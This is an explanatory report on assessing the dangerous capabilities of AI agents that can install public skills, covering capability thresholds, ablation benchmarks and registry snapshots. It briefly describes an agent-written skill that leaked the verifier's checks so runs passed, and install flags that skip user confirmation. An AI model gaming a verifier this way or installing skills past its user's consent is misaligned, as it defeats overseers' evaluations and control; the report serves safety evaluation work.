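# Assessing the capabilities of AI agents that can install public skills, before deployment

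## What is being assessed when an agent can install any public skill?

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as helping a novice break into a computer network, and uses the results to help decide what safeguards the release needs. This approach relies on the developer testing the same thing that people will later use. Since late 2025 that has become less certain, because many agents can load *skills*, small packages of instructions and code that almost anybody can write and publish. Someone who downloads an agent on release day and adds six skills the following month has a different agent from the one the developer tested, even though neither the model nor the program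 around it has changed.

### The parts

The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The *harness* is the program around it. It passes the model its input, carries out the actions requested in the model's output and feeds back the results until the task ends. It also controls what enters the context window, the limited text that the model can work from at one time. A *tool* is a single action that the harness offers, such as reading a file or running a command. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent skills, describes a tool as an atomic operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making inside it.

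A *skill* is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, an open format that Anthropic developed and many agent products now support, requires the folder to contain a file called SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by instructions in any form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, templates and data. Jiang and colleagues compare a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. A tool can run one command, while a skill can explain which commands turn a box of scans into a searchable archive, when to use them, and what to do if one fails.

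A *registry* is a public site or index where people, and sometimes agents, can find and install skills. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, and skills.sh lists skills for many different agents. Publishing is easy enough that a single malicious campaign got nearly 1,200 skills into a major marketplace, as Jiang and colleagues recount.

An agent's *installed set* is the skills available to it in one session, and a *configuration* is one particular combination of model version, harness, tools, permissions and available skills. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill partly as something people can write, version and update without altering the model's weights or the harness's code. This is a problem for evaluators because the agent can change even when its developer keeps the weights and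 code fixed.

### One session, step by step

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the article that presented the Agent Skills format, works through the example of a user asking an agent to fill in a PDF form.

Before the request arrives, the harness scans a few directories, typically one for the current project and one for the user, for folders that contain a SKILL.md. It copies only the name and description from each file into a catalog, usually in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context window). According to an Agent Skills guide for harness builders, each skill adds roughly 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so dozens of skills fit comfortably.

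If the user's message then fits one of the descriptions, the model requests that skill's SKILL.md through its ordinary file-reading tool, and the whole text enters the context window. In Anthropic's example, that file refers to another, forms.md, which the model opens only because the task involves a form. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF. The model can have the harness run this script without loading either the script or the PDF into the context window.

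Evaluators should pay particular attention to a skill's scripts, because a model can run a script it couldn't have written, while written instructions help only as far as the model can follow them. The size of the context window doesn't cap what a skill can contribute, since its files stay on disk until a task needs them. For this reason, Anthropic describes the amount of material a skill can bundle as "effectively unbounded".

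Selection can fail. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, stresses that the match between request and description is probabilistic. The model may not load a badly described skill, or may load a skill and then not follow it. He also points out that a skill is inert text until a model reads it, so every test is of the model and skill together, and the result is a pass rate over several runs. A low score with a skill installed may mean that the skill is ineffective or that the model never loaded it. Users can bypass selection by typing the skill's name as a command, which makes the harness insert the text.

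Even a skill whose folder is on disk may be unavailable to the agent. OpenClaw's documentation page, *Skills*, distinguishes between skills the harness has found, skills that are ready to run and skills the agent can see. A skill may lack a program or access key it needs, or the user's settings may hide it from that agent. Somebody who copies five hundred skills onto a test machine without checking which are available may end up testing an agent with three hundred.

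### Who installs the skill

In the simplest case, a person installs the skills. The user types an install command, the harness comes with some skills, or a project that the user copies from the internet brings its own. Harness makers are wary of the last route. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the company's agent Hermes does not load a project's skills until the user has marked the project as trusted.

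In the other case, the agent searches for new skills itself. OpenClaw's built-in skill search covers only installed skills and never queries ClawHub, but a skill can add that ability. OpenClaw's own code repository includes one, which agent-skills.md's *ClawHub CLI* reproduces, with instructions for searching the registry and installing from it when the agent needs "to fetch new skills on the fly". A better-known example, from the web company Vercel, is skills.sh's *find-skills* (2026), which is meant for when a user asks how to do something that an existing skill might cover. The agent then searches, presents the candidates, and installs one if the user agrees. The copy at Open Skill Index adds a rule of thumb that favors skills with more than a thousand installs and advises caution with those under a hundred.

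User consent is a weaker safeguard here than it sounds. The install command in the workflow on skills.sh includes a flag that suppresses the installer's confirmation prompt, so the user is asked only if the model follows a written instruction to ask. A variant on skills.sh, which very few people have installed, instructs the agent to use that flag every time. An agent that can run shell commands and reach the internet can also run the install command without a finder skill, and OpenClaw warns that its list of permitted skills does not restrict the shell.

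Harnesses differ in when a newly installed skill takes effect. In OpenClaw, an install triggers a new scan, and running sessions pick up the change on their next turn, so an agent can start a task without a skill and finish it with one. Hermes applies installs from its website only to new sessions. Both programs also let agents write and save their own skills, which need not pass through a registry.

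If users install skills by hand, the evaluator can record the installed set before the test as one of its inputs, but if the agent installs skills for itself, the set is partly a result of the run. Access to the registry then becomes one of the test conditions.

### What a capability assessment is for

A system's *capability* is what it can do when someone makes a serious effort to elicit it, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do without that effort. An agent that can write convincing phishing emails but refuses nearly every request for them has high capability and low propensity. Skills can change both. A script adds something the agent can do, while an instruction to skip confirmation changes what it will do unasked. These assessments concern capability, since in the misuse case the user supplies the intention.

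*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses such assessments. The developer works out how people could cause severe harm with a model and which abilities they would need from it. It then builds a suite of tasks to stand in for those abilities and sets a *capability threshold*, the score on the suite at which misuse becomes a real possibility. If the model scores below the threshold before release, the developer can make an *inability argument*, which holds that the system can't do the harm and so needs no special safeguards against it. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards hold up under attack, which is much harder.

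Shah and colleagues define inability as a property of the *system*, but the evidence they describe for it is the *model's* scores. This mismatch does little harm as long as the developer controls everything around the model. Once users can add any public skill, the developer is making a claim about many systems after testing only one.

Success is also much stronger evidence than failure. If an agent completes a task under fair conditions, with no leaked answers or lucky guesses, then it can do the task, even if it fails later. But an agent may fail because the prompt was poor, it needed another hour, or the testers left out a tool. Removing such obstacles is called *elicitation*, and no one can show that they have removed them all. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did.

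An agent may also fail every run by chance. Zero successes in ten independent runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 26%. More runs without a success would lower that limit, but they would not make up for a missing tool or skill.

A measured score is a *lower bound* on capability, meaning the agent can do at least this much. An inability argument needs an *upper bound*, a level that the agent will not exceed however people use it.

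### Five skills and a cookbook

Take an invented agent and a harmless task. A family has scanned 100 handwritten recipe cards and wants a printed cookbook, with metric quantities and an index. The score is the number of recipes that come out right. An invented registry offers five skills:

- *card-reader*, a script that transcribes handwriting
- *kitchen-units*, a table of what a cup of each ingredient weighs
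- *book-layout*, a template with steps for setting pages and building an index
- *house-style*, instructions for rewriting recipes as chatty prose
- *skill-finder*, instructions for searching the registry and installing what looks useful

Write S for the installed set and C(S) for the agent's score with that set, with the model and the harness held fixed.

| Installed set S | C(S) |
| --- | --- |
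| none | 10 |
| card-reader | 30 |
| kitchen-units | 10 |
| book-layout | 15 |
| house-style | 5 |
| card-reader, book-layout | 40 |
| card-reader, kitchen-units | 55 |
| card-reader, kitchen-units, book-layout | 90 |
| those three and house-style | 70 |

Suppose the threshold for a "cookbook-capable" agent is 60. A tester who runs the agent without skills gets a score of 10. Another tester, who tries each of the first four skills alone, gets 30 at best. That tester might add up the separate gains (20 for card-reader, 5 for book-layout, 0 for kitchen-units) and predict 35 for the three together, but the agent actually scores 90 with all three. Kitchen-units adds nothing alone because the agent converts quantities that it has misread, but it helps once another skill fixes the reading. House-style lowers the score in every combination because the model rounds off amounts as it rewrites. Real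 skills can also hurt performance. Jiang and colleagues cite benchmark results in which skills that people had picked for the task helped agents, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves made them slightly worse.

The fifth skill, skill-finder, has no row because the agent's score with it depends on what the registry holds on the day of the test. With skill-finder alone, the agent scores 90 if the search finds the right three skills, 70 if it also returns house-style, and 10 if it finds nothing.

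### The number that a release decision needs

Let R(t) be the set of skills that the registry offers on date t, and let B be a budget of effort: the time and trouble that a user will spend on finding, installing and setting up skills. The developer tests at date t₀ and will test again at date t₁. The number that bears on the release is then

The assessment concerns the highest capability an agent could reach with any set of public skills that a user could assemble within a fixed budget. It covers the skills available on every date in a specified period, including those published after the period begins.

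C* is the best score that any user could get out of this agent, with any affordable selection of public skills, at any time before the next assessment. The inability argument requires C* < θ, where θ is the threshold. A standard test gives C(S₀), the score with one set of skills S₀, which is often empty or just the skills that ship with the product. As long as users can reproduce S₀, C(S₀) can't exceed C*, so the test gives a lower bound on C*, but the argument needs an upper bound.

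The formula uses a maximum because a threshold for severe harm concerns the most successful misuser, whom an average over users would hide. The budget B counts only the effort of the person who installs the skill, not its author's. In principle, skills change nothing for a capable user, who could always have written the same scripts and instructions alone. But a skill that took an expert a year to write may take a novice a minute to install, or less when the agent does the searching, and thresholds often concern what novices can do with help.

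The formula does not account for users switching to another harness or installing skills that no registry lists. OpenClaw, for example, accepts skills from any Git repository or local folder. R(t) is therefore best read as all public skills, though this still excludes the skills that agents write for themselves.

Even setting all that aside, three things about C* remain unknown on the day of the test. The first is which set of skills S is best. The evaluator can't tell from the descriptions, which developers write to promote their own skills. Installing every skill won't reliably give the best result either, because C can fall as S grows. In the cookbook example, the agent does worse with four skills than with three.

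Another question is which combinations matter. Testing skills one at a time and adding up the gains would work only if each skill's contribution were independent, and kitchen-units shows how that fails. Testing every combination is impractical for a large registry. Five skills make only 32 possible sets, but a registry of 10,000 contains about 167 billion sets of three or fewer, and each would need at least one run.

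Finally, R grows over time. Suppose the author of kitchen-units published it three weeks after the agent's release. On the day of the test, the best available set was card-reader with book-layout, at 40. An evaluator who had tried every combination in the registry would have correctly reported that no set reached 60, but three weeks later one did. Removing skills from a registry doesn't reliably reverse this, since copies that users have already installed stay on their machines. The set of skills that someone can combine therefore mostly grows, and the C* that matters is the one at the end of the period, when the registry will hold skills that nobody had written at the time of the test.

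## How much do skills add, and how is that measured?

Nobody can measure C* directly, because it depends partly on skills that don't exist yet. But an evaluator can measure how much a particular set of skills changes a particular agent's score. The method is an *ablation*, in which the evaluator runs the same tasks with and without a component and attributes the difference in score to that component. In the notation above, the difference is C(S) − C(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.

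The difference between an agent's scores with and without skills shows how much a test without skills understates the agent. On the benchmark that several later studies build on, skills add about 17 points out of 100 on average. A gain that large is a reason to include skills in testing, whereas developers could leave them out and lose little if the gain were only a point or two. The gain varies a great deal with the model, the harness and the kind of task.

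### The same task, run twice

That benchmark comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*. It has 87 tasks. Each one comes with written instructions, a container (a disposable, sealed-off copy of a computer system) that holds the data, a reference solution, and a *verifier*, which is a script that checks the agent's output and returns pass or fail. Each also comes with a folder of curated skills, meaning skills that a person has picked as relevant to that task. In one task, the agent has to work out from US Geological Survey streamflow records which river stations are at risk of flooding. The ablation runs like this:

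1. The test program builds a new container without the skills folder and gives the agent the instructions. The agent works until it submits, and the verifier scores the result.
2. The program deletes the container and builds an identical one with the skills folder in place. The instructions are word for word the same and don't mention any skill, so the model has to pick one from the descriptions.
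3. The program repeats both steps until it has three runs of each kind.
4. The evaluators average the three runs for each task, average those task scores over all 87 tasks, and subtract the result without skills from the result with them.

The model, harness, data, computing limits and verifier stay the same throughout. On the flood task, agents without skills passed 1.9% of the time, mostly failing because they tried simple cut-offs or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. With a skill that named the distribution the Geological Survey uses and the function calls to fit it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

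Running the same tasks with and without skills matters because tasks differ so much in difficulty. If each condition used different tasks, an unlucky split could easily produce a ten-point gap even if the skills didn't help. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skill benchmarks it covers share this design, keeping the agent and its tools fixed and changing only whether the skill is present.

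### Points gained and headroom closed

The simplest measure of how much skills add is the absolute gain, in percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's coding harness Codex, passed 46.8% of SkillsBench without skills and 66.5% with them, a gain of 19.7 points.

A gain of 19.7 points means something different to an agent that starts at 10% than to one that starts at 80%, which has only 20 points left to gain. Li and colleagues therefore also report the *normalized gain*, a measure that the physicist Richard Hake used in 1998 to compare physics classes:

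g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

Both scores are fractions between 0 and 1. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, g = (0.665 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.197 / 0.532, so skills closed about 37% of the distance between the agent's score without skills and a perfect score.

The two measures can rank the same agents differently. MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points and GPT-5.5 in the open-source harness OpenHands gained 15.8, but their normalized gains were 20.5% and 32.6% because GPT-5.5 had less room to improve. Near the top of the scale, normalized gain exaggerates small improvements. An agent that goes from 96% to 98% has a normalized gain of 50%, though a few lucky runs could account for the two-point difference.

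A capability threshold applies to a score, not an improvement, so neither measure is what a developer needs for a release decision. If a developer had set a threshold of 60% on these tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex would have scored 13 points below it without skills and more than six points above it with them.

### What SkillsBench found

The current version of SkillsBench covers 18 configurations, here meaning combinations of model and harness, and 9,396 runs. A selection:

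| Harness | Model | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) | g (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 37.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 |
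| OpenHands | GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 20.5 |
| Mean of all 18 | | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |

(Li and colleagues computed the gains before rounding, so some differ by a tenth from the scores beside them.)

Every configuration scored higher with skills, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Testing only without skills would have understated the effect of the harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands, so an evaluator would reasonably have treated the two as interchangeable. With skills, it scored eight points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

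Some of these differences come from whether the model opens the skill at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened one of the task's skills in 90.4% of its runs in Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, but in only 54.0% of its runs in OpenHands. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the bottleneck. That fits GPT-5.5 in Codex, which opened a skill in 99.2% of its runs, better than it fits Gemini in OpenHands. Gemini passed 52.8% of all its OpenHands runs and 68.7% of those in which it opened a skill, though part of that gap may exist because models open skills on tasks where the skills suit them. Opening the skill doesn't explain all the differences, since Opus 4.7 did so slightly more often in OpenHands than in Claude Code and still gained less there.

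The gains also differ by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Cybersecurity, the field closest to what dangerous-capability tests cover, rose 18.9 points, from 29.5% to 48.4%. It had only seven tasks, which Li and colleagues say is too few for anything beyond description, and most of them are defensive, such as repairing known vulnerabilities. Two tasks, detecting an intrusion and auditing software dependencies, gained 81.5 and 59.3 points, while the average score on the other five fell slightly with skills.

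Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 percentage points. When Li and colleagues read runs on these tasks, they found skills that prescribed a heavier procedure than the task needed or steered the agent away from a simpler approach it would otherwise have used.

They also tested skills written by agents. In three configurations, one agent wrote skills for the task, with instructions not to solve it, and a fresh agent then worked with only those skills. All three scored below their own no-skills baseline, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. These scores are weaker evidence about agents' ability to write skills than they seem, because the second agent never opened the skills in 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers audited. Even so, an evaluator can't save effort by substituting agent-written skills for curated ones.

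The gain of 16.2 points on 84 tasks reported in papers such as *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) comes from an earlier version of SkillsBench with seven configurations. The two versions have similar average gains, but their detailed results differ. In the earlier version, the largest gain was 51.9 points in healthcare, a category the current version doesn't have, and self-written skills scored only 1.3 points below the baseline.

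### Keeping the answer out of the skill

An ablation can be misleading if the skill contains the solution, because the arm with skills then measures whether the agent can copy, and the skill's author can make the gain as large as they like. To guard against this, Li and colleagues require contributors to take their skills from public repositories or earlier work, independently of the benchmark. Another agent then runs an automated check and rejects any skill that contains filenames, paths, specific numbers or expected outputs from the task, or the exact commands that solve it. A maintainer also spends at least half an hour reviewing each submission. Of 400 submitted tasks, 87 were accepted, though many of the others failed for reasons besides leaked solutions.

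The self-written skills didn't go through these checks, and at least one contained a leak. In that task, the agent had to stop elements of a web page from jumping around as the page loaded. The agent writing the skill had access to the same system that the verifier would later examine, and the skill it wrote named the faulty components, listed every element the verifier would check and gave the order of repairs. Claude Code passed every run with that skill and failed every run with the curated one.

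Other choices in building SkillsBench push its average up without any leak. Reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference, and the guidelines require a task to be much easier with skills. The skills come from the top quarter of public skills, as ranked by the researchers' own quality score, and average 10.1 out of 12, against 6.2 for skills in general. Some of the most helpful skills also state the exact file format that the verifier checks, which is partly general knowledge and partly a hint about the marking scheme. So 16.6 points is the average gain from good skills on tasks that suit them, and a user who installs a few skills at random should expect less.

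The leakage rule may need adjusting for dangerous capabilities. A public skill with a working exploit for one named product would fail the check because it solves a single case and not a class of problems. But a misuser could still install it, and C* covers every public skill. Safety evaluators need to know whether the skill would have existed without the test. Their assessment should cover an exploit script that was already in a registry, but not a skill that someone wrote after reading the verifier.

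### A null result in security exercises

Chacko and colleagues argue that skills may add little in offensive security. They reanalyzed an experiment on *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string that proves it succeeded. Because the experiment predates the skill format, the agent received all its documentation at the start instead of opening it when needed, but the documentation served much the same purpose as a skill. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each of 15 challenges three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 180 runs with the same tools.

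With only the definitions of its tools (about 600 tokens), the agent solved 35 of 45 runs (77.8%). It solved 37 with lessons distilled from earlier attempts and 38 with templates for different kinds of attack. With all the documentation together (about 36,000 tokens), it solved 39 (86.7%), 8.9 points more than with the tool definitions alone. A standard test across the four conditions gives p = 0.71, which means that if documentation made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 71% of the time. A test for a steady upward trend gives p = 0.25.

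The researchers attribute this result to the feedback the agent received. Its tools returned structured, reliable results within seconds, and an attempted exploit either produced the flag or didn't. An agent that can immediately see that an attempt failed may not need a document warning against it. Chacko and colleagues predict that skills would add more if the same tools returned raw, unstructured text, and they plan to test this experimentally.

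They also acknowledge that the gain may be small because the exercises were too easy. The agent without documentation failed only 10 of its 45 runs, so there was little left for skills to fix. Going from 35 to 39 passes removes four of those ten failures, a normalized gain (g) of 40%, which is higher than for any of the 18 configurations on SkillsBench. On that scale the documentation looks about as useful as the best skills elsewhere, and the small gain in points looks like a ceiling effect. With only ten failures, though, g is very noisy.

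The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. Suppose the true pass rates are 77.8% and 86.7%. The number of runs needed in each arm to detect that gap, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Those two choices give the constant 7.85, which is (1.96 + 0.84)². With p₁ = 0.778 and p₂ = 0.867, the bracket is 0.288 and the squared gap is 0.0079, so n is about 285 runs per arm. The experiment had 45 per arm, so a real gap of 8.9 points would reach significance only about one time in five. A gap of 19.7 points, like that of GPT-5.5 in Codex, would need about 95 runs per arm.

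The formula assumes independent runs, but three attempts at the same challenge are not independent. An agent that doesn't know how to break a certain cipher will probably fail all three times. However, every arm uses the same 15 challenges, so an analysis that compares the arms challenge by challenge can detect a gap with fewer runs. It can't make up for the small number of challenges, because more attempts at the same 15 don't show how the agent would do on others.

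Evaluators have to be careful when they use a non-significant result like this one in an inability argument. In most research, a non-significant gap prevents the researcher from claiming an effect. In a release decision, the developer claims that skills *don't* push the agent past the threshold, and a weak experiment makes that claim easier to reach without supporting it any better. The 95% confidence interval for the documentation's effect runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points. The top of that range exceeds the agent's 22 points of headroom, which shows how rough the approximation is at this sample size. An evaluator relying on this experiment would have to plan for an effect near the top of the range.

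### Controls

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design. It tests the same 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in each of four harnesses on four research tasks in materials science and biology. With three levels of skill access, memory on and off, and three repeats, that makes 3,168 runs. The runs are still in progress, so the paper has no results yet, but the design addresses several problems that evaluators will face.

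Many harnesses keep a memory between sessions, and its notes can carry the same kind of know-how as a skill. If the second run of a task can read what the agent learned in the first, the runs are no longer independent, and the evaluator can't tell whether a skill or a note produced the improvement. Dong and colleagues therefore start every run in their main comparison with a new session, a new workspace and an empty memory, share no history or cache between runs, and write nothing back afterwards. They test the effect of memory separately. A capability evaluator would want both sets of runs, since real users leave memory on.

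Differences in built-in tools can also distort the comparison. A harness with a good PDF reader will seem to gain less from a PDF skill than one without, because it needed the skill less. Dong and colleagues specify the permitted tools for each task, give every harness equivalent versions of them and switch off any tool that only one harness offers. This is right for measuring what skills contribute but less suitable for measuring the most an agent can do, because it may remove a tool that users will have. An evaluator who wants to measure both also needs some runs with the full toolset.

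Running every model in every harness separates the model's effect from the harness's. Much of the existing evidence pairs a model with its own maker's harness, and the Opus 4.7 figures above show how much that choice can matter. But testing every combination takes many runs, so the design includes few tasks. Dong and colleagues estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random, using the same sample for every condition to keep the comparison paired. This is better than treating each run as independent, but four tasks allow only 35 different samples, so the intervals will be coarse until more tasks are added.

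Each agent runs with no skills, with curated skills, and with a whole library of skills installed, where it has to notice which ones apply. The third arm is the most useful addition here. The gap between it and the curated arm measures what the agent loses by having to choose. Searching a large public registry is harder than choosing from an installed library, and this arm doesn't test it. Dong and colleagues also log which skills the agent saw, loaded and used, which helps explain a low score.

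Evaluators also need a rule for runs that break. SkillsBench counts runtime errors as failures, and 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs in OpenHands ended in one. Dong and colleagues rerun or flag any run that stops for reasons outside the agent's control. Their rule is safer for an inability argument, because counting crashes as failures makes an agent look less capable than it is.

Neither design includes a dummy skill as a control, meaning text of the same length that has nothing to do with the task. Without one, researchers can't rule out that some of the gain comes from the extra text and not from what it teaches. This matters for explaining why skills work, but much less for a safety evaluator, who needs to know how high the score goes whatever the reason.

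### Do stronger models gain more?

If skills helped every model equally, an evaluator could measure the gain once and add it to each new model's score. Two larger studies have results that seem to conflict on whether the gain is equal across models.

In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 842 tasks from existing skills and ran eight models on them in the same harness. Each task has a list of requirements, and another model judges which of them the agent has met. Under loose scoring, a task's score is the share of requirements met, and every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points from skills. Under strict scoring, the agent passes only if it meets every requirement. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19.2 points (from 21.7% to 40.9%), while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 5.8 (from 6.8% to 12.6%).

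The researchers conclude that better models make better use of skills, but some of the difference is arithmetic. Tasks in the sample they audited had about eight completion requirements each. If an agent meets each of eight requirements independently with the same probability, raising that probability from 0.80 to 0.86 raises its chance of meeting all eight from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 points. The same six-point improvement from 0.64 to 0.70 raises the chance from 3% to 6%, a gain of 3 points. In relative terms, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 gained equally, each passing 1.9 times as many tasks with skills as without. Stronger models do gain more points, and points are what count against a threshold, but this may not mean that they read skills any better.

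The scoring also favors agents that have the skill. To draft the requirements, one agent attempted each task with and without the skill, and another looked for what the skill had changed. Two human experts then edited the draft. The requirements therefore partly measure whether an agent followed the skill's approach, which an agent without the skill had less reason to do.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, ran seven models on 607 tasks from three benchmarks, including SkillsBench. The models ranged from Gemma-4-E4B, which is far weaker than any model in the SkillForgeBench test, to Claude Opus 5. Across all tasks, skills gave every model a small gain, with no clear pattern from weak models to strong ones.

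The researchers then looked at 103 pairs of task and skill where the results were very different. Frontier models gained 29.2 points on average and weak ones 1.2. But the researchers had picked these pairs mainly because the stronger models gained at least ten points and beat the weak models' gain by at least ten, so the pairs show that such cases exist but not that strong models gain more in general. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs with a skill on these pairs, the agent broke a requirement that the skill had stated outright.

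I expect the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, since SkillForgeBench under loose scoring and the full set of 607 tasks both show modest gains that don't depend much on the model. Strong models gain more from skills when a task is all or nothing. Many dangerous tasks are all or nothing, since an intrusion with one step missing usually fails. For these tasks, a gain measured on a weaker model could badly understate the gain for the next one, so evaluators need to rerun the ablation on each new model.

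### The skills that nobody tested

An ablation compares an agent without skills to the same agent with the skills the evaluator happened to use. Dong and colleagues call curated access an upper bound, which is about right for an ordinary user with an ordinary library, because a person has already chosen the skills. But it isn't an upper bound on C*, because the curator of a SkillsBench task picked skills that looked relevant and didn't try the alternatives. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills while building the benchmark. Each task's skills are also added as one bundle, so the result doesn't show which of them helped, or whether dropping one would have raised the score, as dropping *house-style* did in the cookbook example.

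Rewording a skill can change how much it helps. Yang and colleagues had a strong model, Kimi-K3, rewrite the skills for their 103 pairs so that weak models could follow them more easily. Kimi-K3 saw the task, the skill and the list of tools, but no earlier attempts. Three weak models scored 5.1 to 14.1 points higher with the rewritten skills than with the originals. The original skills had lowered Gemma-4-E4B's score by 8.8 points, to 2.9%, while the rewritten ones brought it to 17.0%, above its score with no skills. Some of that swing is probably noise, since the researchers chose the pairs partly because weak models did badly on them. But an evaluator who tested only the original skills would have reported that they hurt this agent, and would have missed that it could benefit from a clearer version of the same advice.

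## What does a frozen copy of a registry show, and what does it miss?

In the ablations above, the agent receives skills that somebody has already picked. An agent that installs skills for itself must first find them by searching a registry of tens of thousands of folders. Because a registry can change between test runs, several research groups have made a *snapshot*, a dated, frozen copy that the agent searches instead.

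### Building the copy

Many registries are mainly indexes that list each skill's name, description and address, while the folder itself sits on GitHub, a site where people publish code. Making a snapshot therefore means crawling the registry with a program that collects as many addresses as it can, then downloading each folder.

Crawls are never complete. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query. For *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues got around this limit by splitting their search into more than 40 narrower queries, copying whole repositories (project folders) and adding the contents of a registry. They collected 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files, 17,284 of them from a single repository, so a crawler that missed that repository would have lost one skill in eight. SKILL.md files are enough for studying how people write skills, but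 a capability test also needs the scripts and reference files.

Next comes filtering. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *SkillRet*, give the count at each stage for their crawl of one community marketplace:

| Stage | Skills removed | Skills left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crawl | | 22,795 |
| Drop listings with no usable description | 3 | 22,792 |
| Drop skills with more than 3% non-Latin characters | 1,319 | 21,473 |
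| Drop licenses other than MIT and Apache 2.0 | 1,249 | 20,224 |
| Merge skills with the same text | 1,547 | 18,677 |
| Merge skills with the same name and description | 867 | 17,810 |

Researchers who want to publish their snapshot need the right to redistribute the skills in it, which permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 give to anyone. To find duplicates, Kang and colleagues use a *hash*, a function that turns a text of any length into a short string. Identical texts produce the same string, but changing a single word produces a completely different one, so this method misses reworded copies of the same skill. For the part of the collection they test on, they therefore also had a model compare each skill with its nearest neighbors and judge whether one could replace the other.

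The same function can identify the whole snapshot. An evaluator hashes every folder, sorts the hashes and hashes the list. The final hash changes if any file in the copy changes, so another team can check within minutes that it has the same copy. A large crawl may take days, so recording when it started and ended is more accurate than giving a single date.

### Searching it

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test against a snapshot in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They took listings from skills.sh and one other index, downloaded the full folders from GitHub, filtered them by license and quality, and merged duplicates, which left 34,198 skills.

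The agent reaches this collection through a small search server on the test machine. It can search by keyword, which favors skills that contain the query's rarer words, or by meaning, for which a second model turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A hybrid search merges the two rankings with the formula

score = Σ w / (60 + r)

where r is the skill's rank in one kind of search, w is the weight of that search (0.5 by default) and the sum runs over both. A skill in first place by keyword and 40th by meaning scores 0.5/61 + 0.5/100 = 0.0132. One in fifth place on both lists scores 0.0154 and comes out ahead, so the formula rewards agreement between the searches.

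Following the instructions in a *finding-skills* skill, the agent breaks its task into parts, runs several queries for each, reads the most promising candidates and records its selection. It doesn't need to install anything because the skill folders are already on disk.

Liu and colleagues tested the search by adding SkillsBench's curated skills to the collection and computing *Recall@5*, the share of a task's curated skills that appear among the first five results, averaged over tasks. Using the task description as a single query gave 47.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, writing and revising its own queries, reached 26.6% with keyword search alone and 65.5% with the hybrid search. Counting the first ten results raised the hybrid figure only to 68.3%, so nearly a third of the skills that a person had judged relevant still did not appear.

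How often a search finds the right skill depends on what else is in the pool. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), which also uses *SkillsBench* tasks, found that semantic search ranked a right skill first for 97.7% of tasks in pools of five randomly drawn skills, and for 84.1% in pools of 100. When the other skills resembled the right one, the figures were 70.5% and 53.4%. A snapshot that is smaller than the live registry, or has fewer look-alikes, will make the agent's search look better than it is. Some test pools include look-alikes on purpose. The 26,262 skills that *SkillBrowser* (2026) searches mix the right answers with distractors collected from the web.

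### Six conditions, from handed-over to missing

Liu and colleagues ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times each under six conditions. Each removes a little more of the help that a benchmark normally gives. Two of the three models had these pass rates:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Qwen3.5-397B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, agent decides which to load | 51.2 | 31.6 |
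| Curated skills among distractors, five or so in total | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills included | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

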